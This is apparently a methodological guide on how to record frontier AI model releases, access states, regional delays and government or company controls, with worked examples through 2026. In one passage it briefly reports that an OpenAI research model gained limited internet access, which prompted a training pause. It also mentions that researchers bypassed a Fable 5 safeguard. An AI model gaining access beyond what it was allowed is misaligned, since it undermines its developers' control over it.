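A paper with 2,000 citations would pass the citation test on one page and fail it on the other. Citations are a poor test for recent releases because they take years to build up and many commercial models have no paper to cite. They are better at identifying research that other researchers used, including work that never became a product.

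The user test picks out models that matter outside research. Its weakness is that users usually choose a product, not a particular version of the model behind it. When OpenAI puts a new version behind ChatGPT, it immediately has millions of users, even if it is only a small update. A much stronger model fails the test if its developer offers it only to a few dozen approved organisations.

The cost test works like a moving compute threshold. Its 1% clause sets the threshold once the most expensive model has cost more than $100 million. If the record were $500 million, a new model would need to cost more than $5 million. This keeps routine training runs off the list as spending rises, but the compiler needs cost estimates for both the new model and the most expensive one, and developers rarely publish either. The test will also miss a cheap model that performs as well as an expensive one. Epoch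 AI's staff can add such a model at their discretion if, for example, no other model at that price performs as well on an important task.

Discretion is useful because no written rule anticipates every case, but it is the part of the method that an outsider can't repeat. Epoch AI reduces this problem by publishing examples with reasons, including a paper on how AI performance scales in board games, which it rejected because the paper had few citations, used little compute and didn't try to set a performance record. A compiler who uses discretion should also publish examples with reasons, and mark the rows chosen this way so that readers can remove them.

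Epoch AI has also added criteria. One of its earlier pages lists only citations, improvement on the state of the art and historical significance, so a chart of notable models from that period may leave out expensive or popular models that would qualify today.

### Reporting lags

Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months, so the most recent part of any chart built on its data will show too few models. In its 2025 forecast, the number of notable models per year with known training compute had fallen slightly since 2021. Epoch AI calculated that if growth continued at the 18% a year seen across the whole record since 2010, there would be 162 such models in 2030. If the recent fall was entirely due to late reporting, and growth continued at the 25% a year seen up to 2021, there would be 310.

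The notable label also leaves out many large models. In the same forecast, Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ FLOP, and fewer than half of them (156) were notable.

Lags can affect shares as well as totals. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* found that industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, up from 60% in 2023. Much of that rise may be real. But an expensive company model can qualify on the day of its release, while a university model that depends on citations qualifies only after it has collected enough of them, and models from 2023 had an extra year to do so. Before quoting the trend, it would be worth recounting both years using only models that qualified within, say, six months of release.

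### Flagship labels

Many trackers count a release if the developer treats it as a flagship, meaning its main or most capable model. The rule is quick to apply on launch day and needs no estimates, but it lets developers' marketing influence which releases count. *Visual reference for frontier large language models*, a chart posted on LessWrong, includes models that are "noteworthy in capabilities, price, or tech advancement" and acknowledges that it relies mainly on developers' descriptions to tell a new model from an update.

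The hard cases are usually models with a decimal point in the name. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counts flagships and major new versions, and excludes point releases so that developers can't gain by inflating version numbers. Yet its examples include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which look like point releases. GPT-5.5 may well have been a bigger step than some models with whole version numbers, but the rule has no threshold for how big a step must be to count. SwiftAlerts accepts that others would draw the line differently.

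Some studies choose the developers first. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) has a calendar of 36 "non-frontier" releases, which are flagship or series-defining models from developers other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. It includes Microsoft's Phi-3 mini, a small model with 3.8 billion parameters, and xAI's Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A rule based on compute would put Grok-3 at the very front in February 2025, but the paper classes it as non-frontier because xAI is not one of those five developers.

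### Why published tallies disagree

Four recent tallies show how much these choices matter. SwiftAlerts has the shortest list. Segreto's newsletter article *The Release Clock* (2026) counts flagship text and reasoning models. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) was generated automatically from a public release tracker. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, has the longest list and examines which models reached Europe late or never.

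| Tally | Developers | Period | Releases | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwiftAlerts | 5: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek | Early 2023 to June 2026 | 44 | Flagships and major versions |
| Segreto | 7: the same five, xAI and Moonshot AI | March 2023 to July 2026 | 67 | Flagship text and reasoning models, with same-day families counted once |
| Keenable | 10, including Mistral | June 2018 to July 2026 | 223 | Public frontier language models, without fine-tuned variants |
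| GovAI | 4: Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | June 2018 to May 2026 | 375 | Large language model releases |

The number of developers covered can't explain why some lists are longer than others, since the longest list covers the fewest developers. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) covers 25 organisations from January 2022 to June 2026 but includes only 288 models.

The starting dates also explain little of the difference between the lists. Keenable's list begins almost five years before Segreto's, but it includes only eight releases from before 2023. It has 21 for 2023, 55 for 2024, 84 for 2025 and 55 for the first seven months of 2026.

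Segreto's and Keenable's lists differ in length mainly because they treat different things as a release. For 2025, Segreto lists 24 releases and Keenable lists 84. Some of the extra 60 come from developers that Segreto leaves out, such as Mistral, which has 32 releases on Keenable's list across all years. But even if all 32 had come out in 2025, Keenable would still list 52 from the other nine developers, more than double Segreto's figure. Most of the remaining difference is probably smaller models, minor updates and models released on the same day as part of a family. For example, Segreto counts the GPT-5 family of August 2025 as one release.

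GovAI's list is longer still, with 375 releases from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Keenable lists 116 from the first three and at most 54 from Meta, the number left after subtracting the releases of its five named developers, for a total of no more than 170. The purpose of the GovAI study probably explains much of the difference, since a small model that never reached Europe is as relevant to a study of delays as a flagship.

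The choice of rule can also change which developer appears to be ahead. SwiftAlerts lists 13 releases from Anthropic and 11 from OpenAI, while Keenable lists 27 from Anthropic and 63 from OpenAI. The lists cover slightly different periods, but that can't account for the reversal, as at most eight of OpenAI's 63 releases came before 2023. OpenAI has released many more of the models that Keenable counts and SwiftAlerts leaves out. A claim that either company "releases more models" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which models are counted.

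The choice of rule affects growth less than it affects the counts themselves. From 2023 to 2025, Segreto's yearly count tripled from 8 to 24, and Keenable's quadrupled from 21 to 84. Both lists support the claim that releases became much more frequent, but neither establishes how many frontier models came out in 2025.

### Hindsight

A compiler working in 2026 knows which models from 2023 turned out to matter, and may be tempted to use that knowledge when choosing which releases to include. For example, when Meta announced the first Llama model on 24 February 2023, only approved researchers and officials could get the weights. Somebody leaked them on 3 March, and developers then built many variants (Björkegren, 2026, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*). Any history of open-weight AI has to include Llama, but a rule based on public access or number of users could reasonably have left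 it out in its first week.

The opposite mistake is to include a model because people expected it to matter. In spring 2025, Llama 4 Behemoth looked likely to be one of the year's major releases, and its compute already qualified it for Epoch AI's list. According to Segreto, as of mid-July 2026 Meta had not released another frontier language model since April 2025.

Hindsight can also affect the choice of developers. Björkegren sampled releases from late 2022 onwards, choosing the companies behind the top 50 models on 4 August 2025 on LMArena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers. A developer that led in 2023 but had no model in the top 50 by that date would be missing. Björkegren also left out Moonshot AI and three other Chinese developers because their releases for English-speaking audiences had been more minor. That was a fair description at the time, but extending the sample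 to 2026 with the same developers would leave out Moonshot's Kimi K3.

The best fix is to record two judgements. One column shows whether the release passed the rule on evidence available within a fixed period, such as 30 days after launch. A second, filled in later, shows whether the release proved important and gives the date of that judgement. Charts of pace should use the first column, because it treats old and new releases alike. The second is better for a history of the field, where Epoch AI's criterion of historical significance makes sense because it covers early neural networks that performed worse than rival methods but influenced later work.

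### Applying a rule and testing the result

The rule for which releases count should be written down before anyone draws a chart, and it should specify the developers, dates, types of model and treatment of previews. Otherwise it is easy to adjust the list until the trend looks right. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* went further and registered its list of 46 model versions in advance, so readers can see that two of them later dropped out.

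Two people should then apply the rule separately. Suppose they judge 100 releases. Both include the same 20 and exclude the same 70, and they disagree about ten, with each coder including five that the other rejects. They agree 90% of the time, which sounds excellent. But each has included only 25 releases, so two people picking at random at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

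kappa = (0.90 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.73

This means the coders achieved 73% of the possible improvement over chance. The ten disputed releases are more useful than the score, because such disputes usually come from a vague phrase in the rule, such as "major version". The coders should rewrite the phrase and check every release again, since a private compromise on each case would leave the rule just as vague.

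Both coders also need to read the original sources, because if they copy from the same faulty directory, they will agree on its errors. DemandSphere found two pricing errors in its tracker within two months and traced both to the same outside directory. It then checked all 18 of its OpenAI entries against OpenAI's documentation and found mistakes in nine, according to its log for 30 September 2026.

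Rejected releases should stay in the table, each with the reason for its rejection. This takes almost no extra work and lets a reader apply a different rule without starting again. The stock-market study similarly prints both its frontier and non-frontier calendars, so anyone who thinks Grok-3 belongs on the other list can move it and recalculate.

The last step is to calculate every result twice, under a loose rule and a strict one. A loose rule might include every text model version that the chosen developers released to outsiders, including small models and previews. A strict one might keep only models that set a new ECI record when they came out. Keenable's report includes such a comparison, with 223 releases under the loose view and 27 benchmark leaders under the strict one. Releases on the full list kept getting more frequent, while the gaps between benchmark leaders widened again in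 2026.

Changing which releases count can cancel a finding. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that yields on long-term US government bonds, the returns investors get for holding them, fell around the releases of leading AI models. Almost all the models in their sample were closed. Björkegren later added open-weight releases, for a total of 47, 24 closed and 23 open. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points within 15 trading days either side of a typical closed release, and rose by about the same amount around a typical open one. Across all 47 releases, the effect was roughly zero.

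Björkegren cautions that the sample is small and that release dates may coincide with other market news, so the rise around open releases could be noise. The earlier result still holds for closed models. But for this larger sample, it would be wrong to say that bond yields fall when companies release AI models, and only a second run with a different inclusion rule showed this.

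## Recording who could use each model, and when

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, reached different organisations on different dates. Twelve named launch partners were already using it in March 2026. Anthropic announced it on 7 April under a programme called Project Glasswing, which gave those partners the model for defensive work. More than 40 other organisations, which Anthropic didn't name, also got it. IBM announced on 19 May that it had joined, and on 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Chinese and Russian companies could not get the model at any point.

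Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, used these dates to measure the effect of access, and found that the named firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese technology firms. Such estimates depend heavily on the access dates. The named firms' disclosures nearly doubled in March, so an analyst who dated access from the April announcement would count part of the effect as normal behaviour. Mosk also had to end comparisons with other non-Chinese firms in May, because the June expansion gave the model to organisations that nobody outside Anthropic could identify.

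Access is best recorded as an interval during which a particular group can use a model by a particular route. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) splits access into three parts: what the developer shares (such as outputs or weights), what people may do with it (such as query it or train it further), and which group gets it. The groups include the developer's own staff, governments, trusted auditors and industry partners, researchers, and the public. A chronology adds the place and the start and end dates.

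Government testers need their own rows because they can gain or lose access when nobody else does. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covers reports that neither company would give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests them. A compiler should record this as a reported plan and leave the entries for the institute's access to earlier models unchanged.

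### The gradient of release and later scales

Scales of access go back to Solaiman's 2023 gradient, which has six levels:

1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the system.
2. Gradual or staged: the developer releases it in steps.
3. Hosted: people use it through a simple interface on the developer's servers.
4. Cloud or API: programmers can send it requests, and sometimes train it further.
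5. Downloadable: people can get the weights, but the developer withholds other parts, such as the training data.
6. Fully open: every part is public.

Solaiman treats gating, the selection of who gets access, as a separate choice from the route of access. A developer can gate a hosted model, an API or even a download, although people who have downloaded the weights can pass them on. The distinction is useful, and an access record needs to include both the route and the group allowed to use it.

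"Gradual or staged" describes a path through the other access levels and can't show who had access on a given day, so it doesn't work as an access state. Stability AI, for example, first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to release the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 went from hosted access to an API after seven months. Each model needs at least two rows, and the row for Stable Diffusion's weights should list the leak as the cause, because it came before the planned release.

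Later scales divide the levels more finely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (2023) puts gated and ungated downloads on separate levels. Epoch AI divides open weights by licence into unrestricted, restricted and non-commercial, and separates models with an API from those available only through a hosted product. The licence can matter a good deal to a business. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, but a company with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a Z.ai security review before it can sell the model as a service.

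Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index V1.0* also separates APIs that return all of a model's output from those that hide some of it, such as the reasoning. It puts Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the first group and GPT-5.1 in the second. This distinction is important to researchers who study how models reason, but it doesn't change who can use the model, so it can go in a notes column.

In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) made a larger change by separating availability from access. A model is available once its developer releases it, but people also need money, hardware, a usable interface and documentation to use it. They estimated that running even a compressed version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B locally would take at least $200,000 of chips. The record should still list the model as "open weights", with the hardware requirement beside it, because the cost will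 fall without any decision by Meta.

None of these scales includes dates. Epoch AI labels the accessibility of 2,881 of the 3,731 models it lists, but its published fields don't show when each label started or stopped applying.

### A coding scheme

The states below cover most cases. A model can be in several at once, since different groups use it by different routes.

| State | Who can use the model | How to code it |
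|---|---|---|
| Internal only | The developer's staff | Enter only if a source confirms it |
| Waitlist | Nobody new | Applicants have no access until the developer admits them |
| Limited preview | Partners or testers chosen by the developer | Name them, or give their number |
| Trusted access | Users approved by the developer or a government | Say who approves them and on what test |
| App | Users of a website or app | Say whether they must pay |
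| API | Programmers | List the countries the developer serves |
| Open weights | Anyone who can download the files | Start when the complete files are public, and note the licence |
| Regional exclusion | Nobody in a named place, by a named route | Use only while people elsewhere have that route |
| Withdrawn | Nobody, by a route that was once open | Give the cause, such as retirement or an order |

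Here is how the scheme works for Heron 3, the invented successor to Heron 2. All the dates are in 2026.

| Group | Place | State | First day | Last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight partner companies | US | Limited preview | 12 January | 1 March |
| Applicants | Everywhere | Waitlist | 2 February | 1 March |
| Approved security teams | US, UK | Trusted access | 16 February | 29 November |
| Programmers | Everywhere | API | 2 March | 29 November |
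| Subscribers | US, UK | App | 2 March | 29 November |
| Subscribers | EU | Regional exclusion (app) | 2 March | 10 May |
| Subscribers | EU | App | 11 May | 29 November |
| Anyone | Everywhere | Open weights | 1 September | Still open on 5 December |
| All users of Alder's servers | Everywhere | Withdrawn (retired) | 30 November | Still closed on 5 December |

To find out who had Heron 3 on a given date, an analyst keeps the rows for access that began on or before that date and had not yet ended. On 20 February, only the eight partners and the approved security teams could use it. On 1 April, programmers everywhere, the security teams, and subscribers in the US and UK could use it, but subscribers in the EU could not. A single "released" field would contain "yes" on both dates.

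If an interval is still open, the last column gives the date of the latest check. If the column were blank, a reader couldn't tell whether access had continued or nobody had checked.

### Delays in the EU and UK

GovAI's 2026 study used regional coding to compare when 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reached the US, the EU and the UK. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. Delays generally became less common over time. GovAI suggests that this may be because the companies became more commercial and better at compliance, or because regulators had made the rules clearer.

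GovAI counts 68 delays and non-releases, but it probably counts a model twice if it was late in both the EU and the UK. Eleven per cent of 375 is about 41, and 7% is about 26, which makes 67. If the 68 were all different models, they would make up 18% of the dataset, and almost none of the models late in the UK could also have been late in the EU.

The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each case. They "tentatively" attribute 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation, while allowing that it may not have been the only cause. Nine cases seemed to have a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product, and the other three were not assigned one. The cases attributed mainly to regulation therefore make up 82% of the total, or 86% of those with an assigned cause.

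Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, particularly its rules on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seemed to face more difficulty than text models. The EU had more delays than the UK, although their data protection laws are similar. GovAI thinks this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models.

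*GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) led with the contrast between the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and its newer AI Act. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models covered only the last ten months of the data, and regulators couldn't enforce them until August 2026, so the study provides little evidence about the Act's eventual effect.

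The evidence for what caused a delay is weaker than the evidence for release dates. Companies rarely explain a delay in full, and they probably find it easier to blame a regulator than to admit that they are short of chips. Anthropic's Claude apps, which reached Europe in May 2024, are a typical case. heise online's *Claude now also available in Europe* attributed the wait to stricter data protection rules, but relied on other media reports. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude 3 now available in the EU and as iOS app* adds some support. At the launch, Anthropic made its Irish subsidiary legally responsible for European users' data and changed how long it kept that data. These changes suggest that Anthropic had compliance work to do, but not that this work took up the whole delay.

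Some changes in access have much better evidence for their cause. On 30 March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, as *Deconstructing The Ethics of Large Language Models* (2024) recounts. The regulator stated its reason in the order. A chronology should grade each cause by its evidence: an official order, a statement by the developer, a press report or the compiler's inference. Some rows also need to cover a single country, since the Italian order didn't apply to the rest of the EU.

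Without such a grade, later accounts soon leave out the uncertainty. Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* omits the word "tentatively" when it gives regulation as the primary cause of the 56 cases. It also opens by saying that the rules are stalling AI adoption, which GovAI didn't measure.

### Seventy-one days without Claude 3 Opus

GovAI also checked how long Europeans had to wait for the model ranked highest on the ECI. Users in the UK never had to wait, but users in the EU waited 71 days for Claude 3 Opus in Anthropic's web app while Opus was the top model. Programmers in the EU could still use Opus through the API from the same day as those in the US.

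A software company in Berlin could therefore build Opus into a product in March 2024, while an office worker there had to wait until May or use a VPN to hide their location. Coding the whole EU as either "delayed" or "not delayed" would be wrong for one of them. The length of the delay is also slightly uncertain. Anthropic released Opus on 4 March, and AFP's *Anthropic AI assistant 'Claude' arrives in Europe* (2024) dates the European launch to 13 May, 70 days later. GovAI's figure may differ because it counted both end dates or used 14 May.

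Countries outside the study can follow a different pattern. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude to Canada*, Canadians got the app and the API on the same day, so programmers there had no head start. The same page says that users needed a paid monthly subscription to use all the models, including Opus. An app row for Opus should therefore list the group as "subscribers", even though Claude also had a free version.

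Official records may eventually help date European releases. Under the AI Act, developers must publish summaries of their training data, and these can include a "date of market placement". AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* shows that this source is still incomplete. A single date would probably record only when the first access route opened. For Opus that was the API, so the date would not show when the model reached the app.

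The UK figures show how different a count of delayed models is from a count of days without the best one. Companies delayed or withheld about 26 releases there, yet the UK never went a day without access to the top model. The second measure counts only the days when a model was both in the lead and unavailable in the region:

days without the best model = sum over leading models of max(0, min(R, E) − S)

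S is the day a model takes the lead, E is the day it loses the lead, and R is the day it reaches the region. Suppose a model leads for 40 days from its US release and reaches the EU after 71. This adds 40 days to the EU's total time without the best model, because a better model was available for the other 31. A small model that never leads adds nothing to this total even if it arrives 200 days late, but it still counts as one delayed release, the same as a flagship that arrives two days late.

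The count of delayed models is better for studying how often companies hold products back, and it includes image and voice tools, which some users need more than they need the top model. The count of days is better evidence for a claim that Europe lacks access to the frontier, but it can exaggerate the loss if the second-best model is almost as good. The analyst has to calculate either count separately for the app and the API.

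### Trusted-access programmes

GovAI found no delays in publicly released models reaching the EU or UK during the first five months of 2026. It did find several models, including Claude Mythos, GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT-Rosalind (OpenAI's life sciences model), that developers had given only to selected organisations. A yes-or-no "released" field can't represent this limited access. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) reported in June that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had recently got access to Mythos. Entering "yes" for the EU would suggest that European companies in general could use it, while "no" would leave out ENISA. The same problem arises in the US, where most companies didn't have access either.

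Trusted-access programmes also vary widely in size. Glasswing began with a few dozen organisations. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber has identity checks for individuals, a separate path for companies, and an invitation-only track for researchers who need a more permissive model. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), OpenAI later described expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, alongside a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber. Both programmes count as trusted access, so the record should give the number of users admitted as well as the access state.

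For some models, trusted access is a short stage before a wider launch. According to DemandSphere's log, OpenAI first opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations approved by the US government, then to the public on 9 July 2026. One entry dates the preview to 25 June and another to 26 June. On 30 September, Google released Gemini 4 Argon to vetted cyber defenders through its Fairwind programme and said paying customers would get access later. Someone compiling a chronology can't know in advance how long such a stage will last, so they should leave its end date blank until the developer admits a wider group.

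Approved users may also get fewer restrictions on the same model. Google gives its Fairwind defenders Argon without the usual limits on cybersecurity work. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share one underlying model, but the public version, Fable 5, passes some sensitive questions to an older model. Since September, DemandSphere has given restricted versions like these their own entries. That suits a list of products, but it would list one model as two in a record based on fixed weights. Such a record works better with one entry for the model version and a separate access row for each group of users, with a column for safeguards. If a developer doesn't say whether a "cyber" version has its own weights, the row should note that.

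### Promised weights and retired names

Developers often announce a model as open before anyone can download it. The model's recorded state should stay closed until the files are public, because promised dates slip. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, promised the weights of its M3 model for around 11 June 2026, but on that day its Hugging Face page still had only older models. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in mid-August and said the weights would follow in about two weeks, after a safety evaluation. DemandSphere listed the model as closed and changed the entry once the files appeared on 28 August. Some news outlets reported that day that nothing had come out, so it's worth checking the download page itself.

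A chronology should list a model as open-weight only from the date its weights are published, but this rule is easy to break. DemandSphere described Kimi K3 as "open-weight" on 18 July, nine days before Moonshot AI published the weights. An analyst who did this regularly would underestimate how far open models trail closed ones, and would count some models as open even if their weights never came out. A promise to release weights should have its own row, with the date the developer made it and the release date it gave, so that readers can see which developers keep to their schedules.

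A model can remain usable after its developer withdraws it from an API. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released a preview of V4 Flash on 24 April 2026, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify the weights, and replaced it with a retrained version on 31 July. The retrained version has different weights, so it needs its own entry, although DemandSphere updated the existing one. DeepSeek retired V4 Flash on 10 September, which ended the API interval, but people who had downloaded the weights could keep using them. Requests to the old API name now go to V4.1 Flash, the model's successor, so a program that checks only whether the name still works would miss the retirement.

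## Recording laws, government orders and company restrictions

The entry for a control event, such as DeepSeek's decision to retire V4 Flash, needs separate fields for what the decision covers and what it changes. This is because an order can cut off people it never mentions, and some rules never affect anyone.

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Actor | The body that made the decision, and who signed it |
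| Kind | Binding rule, binding order, voluntary arrangement or company decision |
| Authority cited | The law or power the actor relies on, and whether anyone disputes it |
| Thing controlled | Hosted access, weights, chips or a training run |
| Models covered | The exact versions |
| Legal scope | The users, places and access routes that the text covers |
| Actual effect | The users who gained or lost access, with links to their access rows |
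| Announced | The day the actor made the decision known |
| In effect | The day the text starts to apply |
| Enforced | The day from which breaking it has consequences |
| Ended | The day it lapsed or the actor withdrew it, wholly or in part |
| Stated reasons | One entry for each party, marked as that party's account |
| Sources | The text itself if it is public, then statements and news reports |

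### Four dates for one rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, meant to control exports of advanced chips and model weights, shows why a control event needs four dates. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the Commerce Department issued the rule on 15 January 2025 but made it effective from 13 January. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, and until January 2026 for some provisions.

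On 13 May 2025, two days before the main deadline, Commerce announced that it planned to rescind the rule and would not enforce it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded from that date. But GAO found that Commerce had only begun the rescission process and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO concluded that the planned rescission wasn't yet a final action, but that the instruction not to enforce counted as a new rule, which Congress could review.

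The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, later wrote a final rule that would have rescinded parts of the old one. The blog post *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent the new rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and had withdrawn it by mid-March.

The "ended" field for the Diffusion Rule should therefore be blank, and the "enforced" field should read "never", with a note about 13 May. No access rows link to the rule. A chart that shaded early 2025 as a period of restricted access because of this rule would show a restriction that companies did not yet have to follow.

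### Binding rules, voluntary arrangements and company decisions

A document can be binding on only some of the groups it covers. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told US agencies to design a framework under which AI developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The agencies had to do this, but the order does not require developers to take part, as Hogue-Spears points out in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*. In a chronology of model access, the order counts as a voluntary arrangement because developers release the models.

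Some fields in the entry for the US order will have to read "not public". The threshold that determines which models the order covers is classified, so an outsider can't fill in "models covered" until the government or a developer names one. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* compares the order with the EU's AI Act, which gives the EU's AI Office published powers to demand information and evaluate models.

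OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is harder to classify because accounts of the government's role conflict. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) is dated 26 June, which settles the conflict between 25 and 26 June in DemandSphere's log. In that post, OpenAI said it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request and didn't want such a process to become the long-term default. Hogue-Spears reports that a White House official said "no such permission is required or granted". But TechSpot, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff the administration would approve customers case by case.

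No published order obliged OpenAI to wait, so the row should read "voluntary arrangement", name the government as the party that asked, and note the dispute over how voluntary it was. Calling it a company decision would hide the government's part. Companies also faced background pressure. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the order's pathway, according to S&P Global (2026).

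Records of company decisions also need to specify what each decision controls. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) reported that OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on 18 August 2026. A second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a research model had gained limited internet access.

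Both pauses stopped work inside OpenAI, so neither counts as a change in customer access. They can go in the log with "training run" as the thing controlled and "actual effect" left blank. A compiler who wanted to attribute an 11-day delay in a release to the second pause would need evidence of OpenAI's schedule before and after the pause. The August row also needs a separate start date, since 18 August is only the date of the announcement.

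### The restriction of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted two hosted models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. These are the main events, with the customers who could use each model afterwards:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind of entry | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Release | General public | A few trusted partners |
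| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreign access to both | Control event | General public | A few trusted partners |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends both models | Access change | None | None |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts listed organisations from the licence for Mythos 5 | Control event | None | None yet |
| By 30 June | Anthropic restores Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations | Access change | None | Approved US organisations |
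| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls on both models | Control event | None | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide | Access change | General public | Approved US organisations |

Most of these dates have more than one source. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the release the day it happened. Anthropic received the order at 5:21pm Washington time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was already 13 June in Tokyo, so the row should include a time zone. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report based on a copy of the order, confirms the date and that Anthropic took the models offline that day.

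The date of Mythos 5's return is the least certain. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) opened by describing the models as back online on a limited basis. But Anthropic's spokesperson said in the same article that the company was still working to restore access for the approved organisations, and Fable 5 was still under the full restriction. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, reports that those organisations had their access back. Access therefore returned between 26 and 30 June.

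Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn". Bove's (2026) *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* confirmed on 1 July that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 globally.

Even that restoration needs more than one row. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own apps and API on 1 July, but Anthropic had promised only to bring it back to the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft "as quickly as possible", so a business that bought the model through Amazon may have waited longer. Anthropic also added a safeguard that blocked more requests, including some harmless coding work. This change belongs in the safeguards column, and the model version stays the same.

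Later summaries of the case contain errors that a compiler could easily copy. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) dates both letters correctly but puts them one week apart, when they were two weeks apart. S&P Global described the restriction as "partially reversed" after about two and a half weeks, although Lutnick had withdrawn it in full. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, says the White House ordered the suspension, but the order came from the Commerce Department.

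It's safer to decide which interval matters and then calculate its length from the dates. The controls lasted 18 days, but Fable 5 was unavailable on Anthropic's own services for 19 days, and the approved US organisations were without Mythos 5 for 14 to 18 days.

### Two accounts of the reasons

The government and Anthropic disagree about why the order was necessary, so the row should include both accounts. In the order, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The administration also told Axios that Amazon had raised concerns about the models' safeguards and that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. But Kessler later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He added that the letter hadn't needed approval from the departments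 that normally review export licences.

Anthropic said the order gave no specific details of the concern. The company understood the concern to be about a report that researchers had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards. It called the finding narrow and minor, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same level of ability. In its 30 June post, after further tests, it repeated that less capable models could do what the report described. Anthropic complied with the order but objected to recalling a commercial model on that basis.

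The evidence behind the order and the date when officials first warned Anthropic could help settle this. Four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for this information on 18 June. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they also asked whether other models had the same capability and whether the government had tested them to the same standard. Until the answers are public, a chronology should record the reasons for the order as disputed, though the dates are well established.

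### Legal scope and actual effect

The order on Fable 5 was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. According to Harvard Law Review's essay, it covered sending the models outside the United States and releasing them to foreign nationals, including those inside the country and those employed by Anthropic. Its definition of foreign nationals left out US citizens and lawful residents, so the order did not ban Fable 5 for everyone.

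The order applied immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all customers. A US citizen in Boston lost access to Fable 5 at the same time as a French citizen in Paris, although the order covered only the French user. A compiler who inferred the effect from the legal text would wrongly record that Americans still had access, while one who inferred the legal scope from the effect would wrongly record Commerce's licence requirement as a worldwide ban.

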